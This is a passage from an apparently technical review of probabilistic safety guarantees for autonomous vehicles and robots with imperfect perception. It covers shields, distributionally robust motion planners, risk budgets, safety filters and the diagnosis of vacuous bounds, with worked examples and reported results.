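The guarantee depends on two independence assumptions. First, the binomial intervals treat frames as independent trials. A 5-metre bin holds about 4,300 frames, but they come from only 500 approaches. If all the frames from one approach agreed, the bin would contain only 500 independent results, and the confidence interval would have to be nearly three times as wide. Second, the error model, like that of Corso and colleagues, assumes that detection depends only on the current state, so streaks of misses can make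 the calculated crash probability too low. Engineers could add the number of recent misses to the state, but this would create more bins with less data in each.

### Choosing actions when the state is uncertain

The models so far predict what a given controller will do. While the vehicle is driving, the controller must also choose safe actions from the classifier's reports alone, because it cannot see the state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) adds a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions before the vehicle carries them out. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision process whose state is hidden. In the interval version, the probability of each report in each state lies in an interval, which Scarbro and Mangal compute from labelled data by the Clopper–Pearson method.

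The shield starts from a list of the actions that would be safe in each state if the state were known. It also keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state given all the actions and reports so far. Because the error rates are uncertain, many beliefs fit the same history. The shield admits an action only if, under each of these beliefs, the action is on the safe list with probability at least $\beta$.

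Scarbro and Mangal give a small example with two states that never change. The probability of state 1 is currently between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier then gives a report that has probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest new probability of state 1 combines the lowest prior with the least favourable rates:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.538.$$

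The opposite choices give the highest value, 0.871. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it at $\beta = 0.5$ and blocks it at $\beta = 0.6$.

With more states, the exact set of beliefs quickly becomes too large to track, because each report can multiply the number of extreme cases. The shield therefore tracks only lower and upper limits on each state's probability, which it finds by linear programming. These limits contain every possible belief, so the approximation can block a good action but can't allow one that fails the test.

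If an admitted action keeps the system safe with probability at least $\gamma$ whenever it is on the safe list, the system stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$. This bound holds with a chosen confidence over the data used to compute the intervals. In the experiments, $\gamma$ was 1. For the taxiing aircraft, with $\beta = 0.95$ and 20 steps, the bound is 36%, while 66% to 73% of simulated runs avoided failure. A 95% guarantee over 20 steps would require $\beta$ to be about 0.997.

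Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields in 200 simulated runs each. A trained controller proposed the actions, and a run counted as stuck if the shield blocked every action. The table gives each shield's results at the setting with the fewest failures. For these results, each run used one set of error rates drawn at random from the intervals. The second task is to cross a grid with obstacles, where 50 states produce only three different reports.

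| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Grid: failed | Grid: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 5.5% | 80.5% |
| Single belief from point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52.5% |
| Latest report only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1% | 99% |
| List of possible states, without probabilities | 9% | 91% | 1% | 99% |

The envelope reduces failures compared with a single belief, but it leaves more runs stuck, especially on the grid. The two shields with the fewest failures completed no runs. In a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, each report nearly identified the state. The simpler shields all failed in at most 3% of those runs and never got stuck, so an envelope would have added little. The envelope was also too slow for that task and for a fourth task with 344 states. On the taxiing task, one decision took 83 milliseconds with the envelope and 9 microseconds with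 a single belief.

The guarantee allows the error rates to change at every step, as long as they stay within the intervals. This is more cautious than the experiments, where the rates stayed fixed during each run, and it accounts for part of the blocking. The guarantee doesn't cover errors with a lasting cause, because the intervals describe the average rate in each state and not the rate after a previous error.

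Such errors do more damage when the shield has a memory, because it counts each repeated report as new evidence. In the two-state example, a second identical report raises the lowest probability of state 1 from 0.538 to 0.67, and a third raises it to 0.78. At $\beta$ = 0.75, the shield would then admit an action it had blocked twice. If one reflection on the tarmac caused all three reports, the second and third add no information, and the lowest probability should still be 0.538.

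## Using the bound inside a planner

Unlike a shield, which checks one action at a time, a planner has to choose a whole path. It can receive a set of distributions for each obstacle's position, and accept a path only if the collision probability stays below a limit $\delta$ under every distribution in those sets. If it received only the most likely position of each obstacle, it would keep the same distance from an obstacle located to within a centimetre as from one located to within a metre.

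### The margin from a mean and a variance

Suppose one side of a parked car is a straight line. Let $Y$ be the vehicle's clearance from that line, which is negative once the vehicle has crossed it. The planner has only the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of $Y$, so the ambiguity set is a moment set.

Let $Z = (m - Y)/s$, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and let $k = m/s$ be the planned clearance in standard deviations. The vehicle touches or crosses the line when $Z \ge k$. For any $u \ge 0$, this implies $(Z+u)^2 \ge (k+u)^2$, so by Markov's inequality

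$$\Pr[Z \ge k] \le \frac{E[(Z+u)^2]}{(k+u)^2} = \frac{1+u^2}{(k+u)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $u = 1/k$, where it equals $1/(1+k^2)$. No lower limit is possible, because a distribution that puts probability $1/(1+k^2)$ on $Z = k$ and the rest on $Z = -1/k$ has the right mean and variance. The worst-case probability is therefore at most $\delta$ exactly when

$$m \ge \sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}\; s.$$

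| Limit $\delta$ | Margin for any distribution | Margin for a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.36 standard deviations | 1.64 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 2.33 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 3.09 |
| 0.00001 | 316 | 4.26 |

With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and a limit of 5%, the planner keeps 44 centimetres from the car, instead of the 16 it would keep if it assumed normal errors. If it used the 16-centimetre margin and the errors weren't normal, the collision probability could be as high as 27%. With the 44-centimetre margin and normal errors, the probability would be about 7 in a million. Dividing $\delta$ by 100 makes the robust margin about ten times as wide, but adds less than two standard deviations to the normal margin over the range of the table.

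The clearance is uncertain because the positions of both the vehicle and the car are uncertain. If the two errors are independent, their variances perpendicular to the line add up to $s^2$. The vehicle is inside an obstacle with several straight sides only if it is on the inner side of every one, so keeping the margin from any one side is enough. The planner can choose a different side at each step.

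### A tree of distributions

Renganathan, Shames and Summers (2020), in *Towards Integrated Perception and Motion Planning with Distributionally Robust Risk Constraints*, built this margin into a planner that works from noisy measurements instead of the true state. The planner grows a tree of possible paths by picking a random point, steering towards it from the nearest node, and keeping the new branch if it passes the collision check. It then reroutes nearby branches through the new node if that gives a better path.

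Each node holds a mean and a covariance for the combined state of the robot and the obstacles, instead of a single state. A Kalman filter estimates the state by combining a model's prediction with each new measurement, and a linear controller acts on the estimate. With linear dynamics, the mean and covariance follow exact formulas whatever the shape of the noise distribution, so the method does not require normal noise. The planner applies the margin at every time step. Between steps, it checks only that the line joining the mean positions misses the obstacles.

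Renganathan and colleagues simulated a robot that moved like a sliding mass among fixed obstacles whose positions it knew exactly. They grew one tree that ignored uncertainty, one with margins based on a normal distribution and one with the wider margins, the last two at a risk limit of 5%. The wider margins closed some narrow gaps near the goal, and the collision check was no harder to compute. The study compares the trees only by appearance and gives no collision rates, so it doesn't show how many collisions the wider margins would prevent.

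This planner models perception as a linear measurement with zero-mean noise of known covariance. This was an early step towards combining perception with planning, but it leaves out the biases of learned detectors.

### Dividing the risk over a run

The 5% limit in that simulation applied to each time step. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one collision is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not they are independent. Over 50 steps the limits add up to 2.5, which is greater than 1 and so gives no useful bound on the risk of the whole run. To limit that risk, the planner needs a total budget $\Delta$ that it divides among the obstacles and time steps.

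Dividing the risk budget equally among the constraints is simple, but it forces the robot to keep a large distance from obstacles. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (Ekenberg, Renganathan and Olofsson, 2022) simulated a planner with a risk budget of 0.1, ten obstacles and 1,000 time steps. An equal division gives each of the 10,000 constraints a limit of 0.00001, so the robot has to stay 316 standard deviations from every obstacle at every step. The position uncertainty was around a centimetre, so the margin is roughly 3 metres in a square 50 metres wide.

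Most of that budget goes unused, because a distant obstacle needs almost none of it. Ekenberg and colleagues therefore start from a proposed path, compute the worst-case probability $1/(1+k^2)$ for each obstacle and step, and add these up. The planner accepts the path if the sum is within the budget for that stretch, and carries any remainder forward to later stretches. Every path that passes under equal division also passes under this rule.

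Suppose the invented vehicle passes one parked car, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and a risk budget of 0.05 over 50 steps. Dividing the budget equally requires a clearance of 3.2 metres at every step. But if the vehicle is beside the car for only two steps and at least 10 metres away for the other 48, the distant steps use at most 0.0048 of the budget in total. That leaves 0.0226 for each near step, which reduces the required clearance beside the car to 66 centimetres.

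Averaged over 1,000 simulations, the tree had 3,101 nodes with equal division and 8,175 with the new rule. With a fifth of the risk budget (0.02), the new rule still produced 3,348 nodes, slightly more than equal division did with the full budget. That is a large gain for a little extra arithmetic, though the node count measures how much of the space the planner could explore, not how often it found the goal.

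Boole's inequality also overestimates the total risk when errors persist. If the planner's estimate of a parked car's position is off by half a metre, it will usually be off by the same amount at the next step, and the sum counts the same error twice. Persistent errors invalidated several of the earlier guarantees, but here they only make the bound looser, provided the mean and variance are correct at each step.

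That last condition is easy to violate. In *Risk Bounded Nonlinear Robot Motion Planning With Integrated Perception & Control*, Renganathan, Safaoui and colleagues (2022) extended the 2020 planner to nonlinear robots and tested one planned path under noise that the plan had not allowed for. They had planned the path using a noise variance of $10^{-7}$ and a total risk of 0.1, divided equally.

| Actual noise variance | Collisions in 1,000 trials, normal noise | Collisions in 1,000 trials, heavier-tailed (Laplace) noise |
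|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 0 | 0 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 495 | 551 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Changing the shape of the distribution made little difference, but increasing its standard deviation a hundredfold caused collisions in about half the trials. This doesn't contradict the bound, because such an extreme increase takes the noise outside the ambiguity set. It does show that the standard deviation is the part of the assumption that matters most. The planner's margin protects against an unknown shape, but it is a multiple of a standard deviation that somebody has to supply.

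### Taking the uncertainty from the network

*DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2025) takes that number from the detector. It uses evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs a distribution over possible error distributions. For each coordinate of an obstacle's centre, the network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The predicted position is $\gamma$, and the expected variance of the data is $\beta/(\alpha-1)$. The variance of the mean, which represents what the network has not learned, is the expected variance divided by $\lambda$, so a low $\lambda$ indicates an unfamiliar obstacle.

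The planner turns these numbers into a margin in four steps:

1. Find the region of means and variances that holds 90% of the network's distribution, counting both coordinates together. The ambiguity set contains the normal distributions in this region.
2. Enclose the region in a rectangle, which gives a range of means and a largest standard deviation. After rescaling, these depend only on $\alpha$, so the planner looks them up in a table.
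3. Enlarge the obstacle along each axis by half the range of means plus 1.755 times the largest standard deviation. The factor is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes of a standard normal variable, so this step limits a conditional value at risk.
4. Pass the enlarged obstacle to a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans the next 40 steps and carries out only the first.

If the mean could lie up to 0.2 metres from the prediction and the largest standard deviation is 0.3 metres, the enlargement is 0.73 metres. If an unfamiliar obstacle raises these values to 1 metre and 0.8 metres, the enlargement becomes 2.4 metres.

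Ham and Ahn tested the planner in the CARLA simulator with a detector trained only on cars. The obstacle was a car in the familiar scenario and a motorcycle in the unfamiliar one, where the laser scanner also sat at a different height than in training. They ran each method 100 times per scenario. Some runs neither reached the goal nor ended in a collision.

| Method | Familiar: reached goal | Familiar: collided | Unfamiliar: reached goal | Unfamiliar: collided |
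|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single position estimate | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Conditional value at risk from five predictions | 93 | 0 | 72 | 28 |
| The same, with a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 | 29 | 0 | 65 | 2 |
| Ham and Ahn's method | 100 | 0 | 95 | 2 |

The Wasserstein planner avoided collisions as well as Ham and Ahn's did, but often failed to arrive. That comparison covers only one radius, and a smaller ball might have done better. Ham and Ahn also claim that only their method becomes more cautious when perception is uncertain, but their measurements don't quite support this. Among successful runs, the average smallest distance from the obstacle's estimated centre rose from 5.0 to 8.0 metres with their method and from 7.7 to 11.4 metres with the Wasserstein ball, so their method's real advantage was that it started from a smaller margin.

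### Whether the network's estimate justifies the set

Ham and Ahn describe their ambiguity set as containing the true distribution with a chosen confidence, such as 90%. This is true if the network's distribution over means and variances is correct. But the 90% comes from that distribution, and nothing in the construction ensures that the set contains the true distribution in 90% of scenes. The experiments report collisions and arrivals but not how often the set contains the true distribution.

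The set also contains only normal distributions. For a single straight boundary, allowing every distribution with the same mean and variance would raise the factor from 1.755 to 3. The network produces a distribution only for obstacles that an earlier detector has found, so if the detector misses a motorcycle, there is no box to enlarge, however well the uncertainty estimate works.

The estimate is therefore a heuristic, but a useful one. A linear Kalman filter computes its covariance from assumed noise levels and not from the measurements, so the covariance does not change in fog. The evidential network at least produced wider margins for the motorcycle, an object absent from its training data.

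Engineers can turn the heuristic into a guarantee with conformal prediction. They take 400 calibration scenes and divide each position error by the margin that the network's output gave for that scene. If the 361st smallest ratio is 1.6, they multiply every future margin by 1.6, and a new error then exceeds its scaled margin with probability at most 0.1. The network's output determines only which scenes get wide margins, and the guarantee comes from the calibration data. A guarantee calibrated on cars doesn't extend to motorcycles, even if the margins widen for unfamiliar inputs.

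Without calibration, the engineers can still test the planner as a whole, like any other controller. Two collisions in 100 runs give a 95% upper limit of 6.2% on the collision probability in the motorcycle scenario. That limit doesn't depend on the network's uncertainty estimate.

### A filter with a backup controller

A safety filter leaves the planning to an existing controller and takes over only when necessary. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a fast controller that ignores safety with a backup controller that brings the vehicle into a set of states where it can stay safe, such as a circular orbit. At each time step, the filter looks for the latest moment when the vehicle could still switch to the backup.

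For each candidate moment, the filter simulates many runs with noise drawn from the nominal distribution, including noise in the obstacles' positions and sizes. It scores each run by its smallest clearance or its final depth inside the safe set, whichever is smaller. The ambiguity set is an infinite-order Wasserstein ball of radius $\beta$. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of noise, a shift within the ball can lower it by at most $L\beta$ in any run. The filter therefore counts every run with a score of $L\beta$ or less as a failure. The share of such runs under the nominal distribution is an upper bound on the worst-case failure probability over the ball.

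The filter then applies the exact binomial limit of Vincent and colleagues, with their correction for choosing among several candidates. It accepts a candidate moment if the limit is at most $(\varepsilon - \alpha)/(1 - \alpha)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted failure probability and $\alpha$ is the probability that the backup controller eventually lets the vehicle leave the safe set. If no candidate passes, the filter keeps the last moment it accepted.

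Cherenson and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ for a simulated vehicle that cannot stop and must steer around two obstacles. They tested each setting from 25 starting states.

| Permitted failure probability $\varepsilon$ | Safe runs | Average time to goal | Time under backup control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 of 25 | never reached | 100% |
| 0.05 | 22 | 7.5 s | 22% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 7.4 s | 26% |
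| 0.5 | 3 | 6.5 s | 32% |

In the first row, the filter rejected every candidate because it had too few simulated runs to accept any, however safe the road was. It used 1,000 runs for each of 50 candidates and an overall error probability of 0.01. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the corrected binomial limit is 0.0085, and the filter could accept at most $\alpha = 0.005$. About 1,700 runs without a failure would have been enough to accept a candidate.

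The last row shows a different limitation, which is that the guarantee covers each decision rather than the whole run. With a permitted failure probability of 0.5, 22 of the 25 runs failed, because the filter makes a new decision at every step and always postpones the switch for as long as the limit allows. Cherenson and colleagues note that a guarantee for the whole run would require smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and of the error probability, which is the same problem as dividing a risk budget.

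The theorem also requires a known radius, a known $L$ and a backup controller with a proven safe set. In the tests with this vehicle, Cherenson and colleagues constructed the nominal noise by moving each sample of the true noise a distance $\beta$, so the radius was correct by design. They also simulated a racing car and a fighter jet, using hand-designed backups that they did not verify. Over 50 trials each, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 76% to 92% for the car, under noise that differed from the filter's model, and from 40% to 88% for the jet. It used the backup 2% of the time in the car and 14% in the jet, and reduced average speed by at most 3%. These are good experimental results for a filter that ran in real time, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

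### Safety margin and failure to arrive

A wide enough margin leaves the planner with no acceptable path. Studies count this outcome differently. In Ham and Ahn's experiment, a run in which the solver found no plan could end without a collision and count only as a failure to reach the goal. Cherenson and colleagues counted such runs as unsafe for two rival methods, which scored 16% and 28% for safety against their filter's 96%. Both choices are defensible, because a car that finds no path can usually brake, whereas the vehicle Cherenson and colleagues simulated has a minimum speed, so it cannot stop. However, the rival methods' low safety scores don't measure how often they would have hit something. A planner also needs a tested response for when its constraints have no solution.

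Reducing the risk budget can abruptly make a road impassable. Suppose the invented vehicle has 1.5 metres to spare beside the parked car. With a risk budget of 0.05, it needs 0.66 metres and drives through. With a budget of 0.01, the distant steps still use up to 0.0048, which leaves 0.0026 for each near step. The required clearance rises to 1.96 metres, so the vehicle has to stop behind the car.

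The engineers could assume normal errors, which would cut the clearance to 28 centimetres, but they would need evidence about events that happen once in several hundred passes. They could also improve the detector. If its standard deviation and the vehicle's position error both fall by half, the combined figure drops from 10 centimetres to 5, and the required clearance falls to 75 centimetres at the same budget of 0.01.

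## Finding out whether a bound is vacuous

A planner may stop behind a parked car because the road is dangerous or because the risk bound is too loose. To tell which, engineers have to find out what makes the bound large.

### Vacuous, weak and unsupported bounds

A bound is vacuous if it excludes nothing that was possible before. An upper bound on a collision probability is vacuous if it is 1 or more. Whether a bound on position is vacuous depends on the surroundings. A margin of 4 metres, though finite, excludes no position in a lane 3.5 metres wide.

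A weak bound rules out some risk levels, but not enough to show that the requirement is met. The invented vehicle's bound of 0.073 is weak if the vehicle may collide in at most 5% of runs, but would be good enough if 10% were acceptable.

An unsupported bound can be as small as anyone likes, because it rests on an assumption that nobody has tested or that cannot be tested with the available data. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) gives an example in which robots can decline to act, with a threshold calibrated so that at most 5% of executed actions break a safety rule. In four test conditions, the median violation rate was between 2.7% and 4.4%. When a parameter $\sigma$ of the test conditions rose to 0.25, beyond the calibrated range, the median rate was 8.7%. The stated limit was still 5%, and the robot acted in 84% of cases, compared with 78% under the original conditions, so an operator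 would have seen no warning in either figure. The paper recommends calibrating up to $\sigma$ = 0.20 if values up to 0.15 are expected, which helps only if somebody can predict $\sigma$.

Engineers can find out why a bound is large by adding its allowances one at a time. In the invented vehicle's bound of 0.073, limited data accounts for 0.013 and the shift for 0.05, so more test runs alone could never bring the bound below 0.06. This doesn't reveal missing conditions or untested assumptions, because they add nothing to the number.

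### A radius that is too large

The table gives the radius at which a collision bound reaches 1, for each ambiguity set and a nominal collision probability $p$. The tolerances found earlier for a limit of 0.05, such as 0.04 in total variation, are far smaller.

| Ambiguity set | Bound reaches 1 at | Value for $p$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $1 - p$ | 0.99 |
| Kullback-Leibler | $\ln(1/p)$ | 4.6 |
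| Chi-squared | $(1-p)/p$ | 99 |
| Density ratio | $1/p$ | 100 |
| Wasserstein (parked-car example) | Average distance to the nearest collision | 1.95 m |

If a share $p$ of runs collide, a density ratio of $1/p$ permits a subpopulation made up only of those runs, so the bound is 1 whenever the permitted share is $p$ or less. In the earlier parked-car example, the Wasserstein bound reaches 1 at a radius of 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 2 = 1.95 metres, and a radius of 0.05 metres already raises it to 0.05.

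The thresholds differ between candidate controllers. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) proves that above a critical radius, the worst case equals the largest possible loss for at least one loss function in the class. The bounds for the other controllers may still be useful.

When the radius is large enough to make the bound vacuous, the engineers have often chosen the wrong distance. For the marked lens in the earlier example, the total variation bound is 1 no matter how good the detector is, while a Wasserstein ball might give a useful bound.

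If the distance is right but the set still contains implausible distributions, the remedy is to add structure to the set. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) define subpopulations by chosen attributes, such as age and race, and set the minimum subpopulation share to that of a group that matters. In their data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the records, which gives a density ratio of 20. At this ratio, the ordinary bound for the invented vehicle is 0.20. If the engineers define subpopulations by weather alone, and the collision rate is at most 0.1 in every kind of weather, the bound cannot exceed 0.1.

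Even a modest density ratio can allow absurd changes, because a ratio of 5 can turn any event with a probability of at least 0.2 into a certainty. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) studies a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. The paper lets the chance of a test change separately for sick and healthy patients, to match any subpopulation containing at least 20% of each group, which allows density ratios of up to 5. In the worst case, every healthy patient gets a test and no sick patient does.

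Thams and colleagues instead specify which mechanism changes and by how much. For a yes-or-no variable, they add a number $\delta$ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^\delta$. Suppose it rained in 10% of the hypothetical vehicle's test runs, all the collisions happened in the rain, and the odds of rain in the new district are at most four times as high. The odds rise from 1:9 to at most 4:9, so it rains in at most 31% of runs and the collision probability is at most 0.031.

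That bound holds only if the collision rates in rain and in dry weather don't change, and somebody has to justify the factor of four. Finding the worst shift is also harder when many mechanisms change at once. Thams and colleagues use a second-order approximation, which in their image-classification experiment found more damaging shifts than reweighting the data did. An approximation can still miss the worst case, so a safety bound also needs a limit on the approximation error.

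### Conditions missing from the tests

A Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared bound can be far below 1 and still not apply, because it doesn't cover conditions with zero nominal probability. Suppose the test course had no snow and the collision probability there was 0.01. In the new district, a tenth of runs are snowy and the vehicle collides in every snowy run, while the other runs are as safe as before. The collision probability is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109, which exceeds the Kullback-Leibler bound of 0.081 at a radius of 0.1.

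The problem is worse when the ball is centred on the recorded runs. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* points out that such a ball contains no continuous distribution. If obstacle positions vary continuously, the ball cannot contain the true distribution at any radius, so the bound needs a separate allowance for sampling error. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) prefers Wasserstein balls for rare events because a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius includes distributions that give some probability to every outcome. But that probability can be tiny. With a radius of 0.1 metres, an outcome 100 metres from every test run can receive a probability of at most 0.001.

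To check for missing conditions, engineers can list the conditions in the new district and count the test runs that include each one. If a count is zero, they can test in that condition, keep the vehicle out of it, or add a separate allowance for it to the bound. If at most 2% of runs will involve unfamiliar conditions and the Kullback-Leibler ball covers the rest, the collision probability is at most 0.98 × 0.081 + 0.02, or about 0.099.

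The allowance works only for conditions somebody has thought of, unless there is reason to believe that the unforeseen ones together stay below 2%.

### Too few runs

Conformal prediction gives an infinite margin if there are too few calibration runs. Without distribution shift, a finite margin with failure level $\delta$ requires at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ runs, which is 99 runs at $\delta = 0.01$. With only 98 runs, the margin would have to be the 99th smallest of 98 errors, which does not exist.

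A shift raises the number. For a total variation shift of $\epsilon$, the condition from Zhao and colleagues becomes

$$K \ge \frac{1-\delta+\epsilon}{\delta-\epsilon}.$$

At $\delta$ = 0.05, the engineers need 19 runs with no shift, 33 with a shift of 0.02, 99 with 0.04 and 999 with 0.049. When the shift reaches the cut-off of 0.05, the margin becomes infinite, and they have to accept a higher failure level, justify a smaller shift or collect data in the new conditions. A Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1 would require about 370 runs.

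Meeting the minimum only makes the margin finite. With exactly 99 runs, the margin at $\delta$ = 0.01 is the largest of the 99 errors, so one unusual run determines it.

Binomial limits on the collision rate have no sharp threshold of this kind. After one safe run, the 95% upper limit is 0.95, which is below 1 but almost useless. It takes 59 runs without a collision to show that the nominal rate is below 0.05, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

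A PAC-Bayes bound can become vacuous if engineers fit the controller too closely to the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, with 400 runs and $\delta$ = 0.05, the complexity term reaches 1 when the divergence of the posterior from the prior is about 789. The bound is then vacuous even if every training run had a loss of 0. A prior closer to the chosen controllers would reduce the complexity term, provided the engineers base it on separate data.

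### Long horizons

Boole's inequality (the union bound) turns a risk of 0.001 per step into a bound of 1 over 1,000 steps. The true probability of at least one failure can be as low as 0.001, if the same few runs fail at every step. If failures at different steps are independent, the probability is 0.63.

It is therefore worth calculating the independent case before looking for a tighter bound. With a failure probability of 0.63, the vehicle itself may need improvement. A tighter bound will help only if failures cluster, and the engineers need data on whole runs to show that.

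Dividing a conformal failure level among the steps can also make a bound vacuous. If Zhao and colleagues had split their $\delta$ of 0.2 among the five predicted steps of the F-16 flight, the margin would have been infinite for any total variation shift of 0.04 or more, and they allowed for a shift of 0.142. Instead, they divide each step's error by a typical scale for that step and use the largest ratio in the run as a single score, so the shift only has to be below 0.2. This requires a separate dataset to set the scales, and the margin depends on the worst step in each run.

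Dividing an error probability among confidence intervals loosens the bound much less. A classifier with 16 states and 16 outputs, like the taxiing model of Scarbro and Mangal, needs 256 intervals. If an error never occurs in $n$ samples, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its probability is about $3/n$. Dividing the 5% among all 256 intervals raises this limit to about $8.5/n$, which is less than three times as large. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that assuming independence could tighten the intervals, but here it would only raise the permitted error probability per interval from 0.000195 to 0.000200.

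Their safety guarantee weakens with the horizon for a different reason. It multiplies a lower bound on safety by itself at every step. The table compares the guarantee with 200 simulated runs at each setting, with error rates drawn at random from the intervals.

| Task | Required belief $\beta$ | Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 0.85 | 20 | 0.039 | 0.565 |
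| Taxiing | 0.90 | 20 | 0.122 | 0.745 |
| Taxiing | 0.95 | 20 | 0.358 | 0.660 |
| Grid | 0.85 | 25 | 0.017 | 0.88 |
| Grid | 0.95 | 25 | 0.277 | 0.94 |

A guarantee of 0.039 is true but rules out almost nothing. Raising $\beta$ from 0.90 to 0.95 nearly tripled the guarantee on the taxiing task, but the share of runs without a failure did not rise. The guarantee is therefore a poor guide to which setting is safest. The observed share of runs without a failure can't replace it, either. On the grid, the shield had blocked every action in most of those runs. The simulations also sampled error rates from the intervals, whereas the guarantee covers every rate in them.

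### Errors that grow from step to step

If each step multiplies a deviation by $a$, 100 steps multiply it by $a^{100}$. For $a$ = 1.1 that is about 13,800, so a disturbance of 0.1 millimetres becomes a deviation of 1.4 metres. For $a$ = 0.9, the deviation caused by equal disturbances at every step never exceeds 10 times one disturbance. The threshold is $a$ = 1, where this deviation grows in proportion to the number of steps.

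A growing bound doesn't prove that the loop is unstable. Suppose two coordinates of a deviation evolve as

$$x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + 2\,y_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = 0.5\,y_k.$$

One step can make a deviation 2.1 times as long. Multiplying this factor over ten steps gives about 1,800, but the largest possible deviation after ten steps is only about 0.04 times the original. The initial growth happens once and then dies away. To find out whether this is the problem, engineers can simulate pairs of runs that start close together. If the runs converge but the bound grows, they should calculate the amplification over the whole run instead of multiplying one-step factors. Herceg and Antunes do this for linear systems, so their penalty $L(K)\rho$ reflects the actual closed loop. (Failing the small-gain condition for camera-based control likewise means that the method gives no bound, not that the loop must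 fail.)

If the amplification is real, the engineers need a controller that corrects deviations faster. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes this explicit for a policy trained on a simplified model, whose commands a lower-level controller carries out. The bound on the probability of a safety violation tightens when the lower-level controller tracks commands better or the initial tracking error is smaller. It also depends on how abruptly the policy changes its commands. Designers can compensate for imperfect tracking by imposing a stricter safety limit in the simplified model, but this leaves the policy less freedom.

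### Losses with no upper limit

A collision loss never exceeds 1, but a loss such as repair cost or squared impact speed may have no upper limit in the model. Very rare events can then make the worst case infinite. In a total variation ball, this happens at every positive radius, because a distribution in the ball can put a little probability on an event of any severity.

The other sets require different conditions on the loss. The table assumes that the loss is never negative and that the radius is positive or the density ratio is above 1.

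| Ambiguity set | Condition for a finite worst case |
|---|---|
| Total variation | The loss has an upper limit |
| Kullback-Leibler | Large losses become exponentially rare under $P$ |
| Chi-squared | The loss has a finite variance under $P$ |
| Density ratio | The loss has a finite average under $P$ |
| Wasserstein of order $r$ | The loss grows no faster than the $r$-th power of distance |

*On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls* (2020) proves that a growth condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient for the worst-case expected loss to be finite, provided the nominal distribution has a finite moment of the same order. For example, a first-order ball of radius $\rho$ allows a share $\epsilon$ of the runs to move a distance $\rho/\epsilon$. Under a squared loss, those runs contribute about $\epsilon(\rho/\epsilon)^2 = \rho^2/\epsilon$ to the expected loss, and this contribution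 grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks. A second-order ball allows them to move only $\rho/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so their contribution stays at $\rho^2$.

Engineers can often use a physical limit to bound a loss that would otherwise be unbounded. If the vehicle hits only stationary obstacles and cannot exceed 15 metres per second, its squared impact speed is at most 225. But a finite bound may still be weak. If 1% of runs end in a collision at 5 metres per second, the nominal average is 0.25, while the worst-case average within a total variation radius of 0.05 is 11.5.

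They can also cap the loss below its physical limit. Herceg and Antunes point out that this takes tedious calibration and makes the loss less sensitive near the cap. If the cap is 25, a collision at 5 metres per second counts as much as one at 15, so the bound gives no reason to prefer the slower collision.

### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy works for every cause, and most of them narrow the claim that the bound supports.

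| Remedy | When it helps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| More data | Sampling error dominates the bound | Test time |
| Structured set | The worst distribution is implausible | Protection against changes outside the structure |
| Shorter horizon | Risks or errors accumulate | Any guarantee after the horizon |
| Stabilising controller | The loop amplifies errors | Speed or responsiveness |
| Restricted operating region | A few conditions cause most of the risk | Service in those conditions |

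The bound for the invented vehicle must fall from 0.073 to 0.05, and more data alone cannot achieve this. If the engineers can show that only the weather changes, with each kind becoming at most three times as frequent, the bound falls to 3 × 0.0227 = 0.068, which is still too high. If they also collect more data and see 40 collisions in 4,000 runs, the upper limit on the nominal rate falls to 0.013 and the structured bound to 3 × 0.013 = 0.039, which meets the requirement.

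Restricting the operating region can also lower the bound without new tests. Suppose the radius leaves 5% of runs unrestricted, and trams, which the test course lacked, account for 3 of those 5 percentage points. Keeping the vehicle off tram streets reduces the radius to about 0.02 and the bound to 0.043. A map is enough to enforce that rule. A rule against driving in fog is harder to enforce because the vehicle has to recognise fog, and whenever it fails to, it leaves the region that the bound covers. Dean and colleagues restrict the region through the controller, which keeps the vehicle near the tested states, but their guarantee depends on a slope that samples alone cannot establish.

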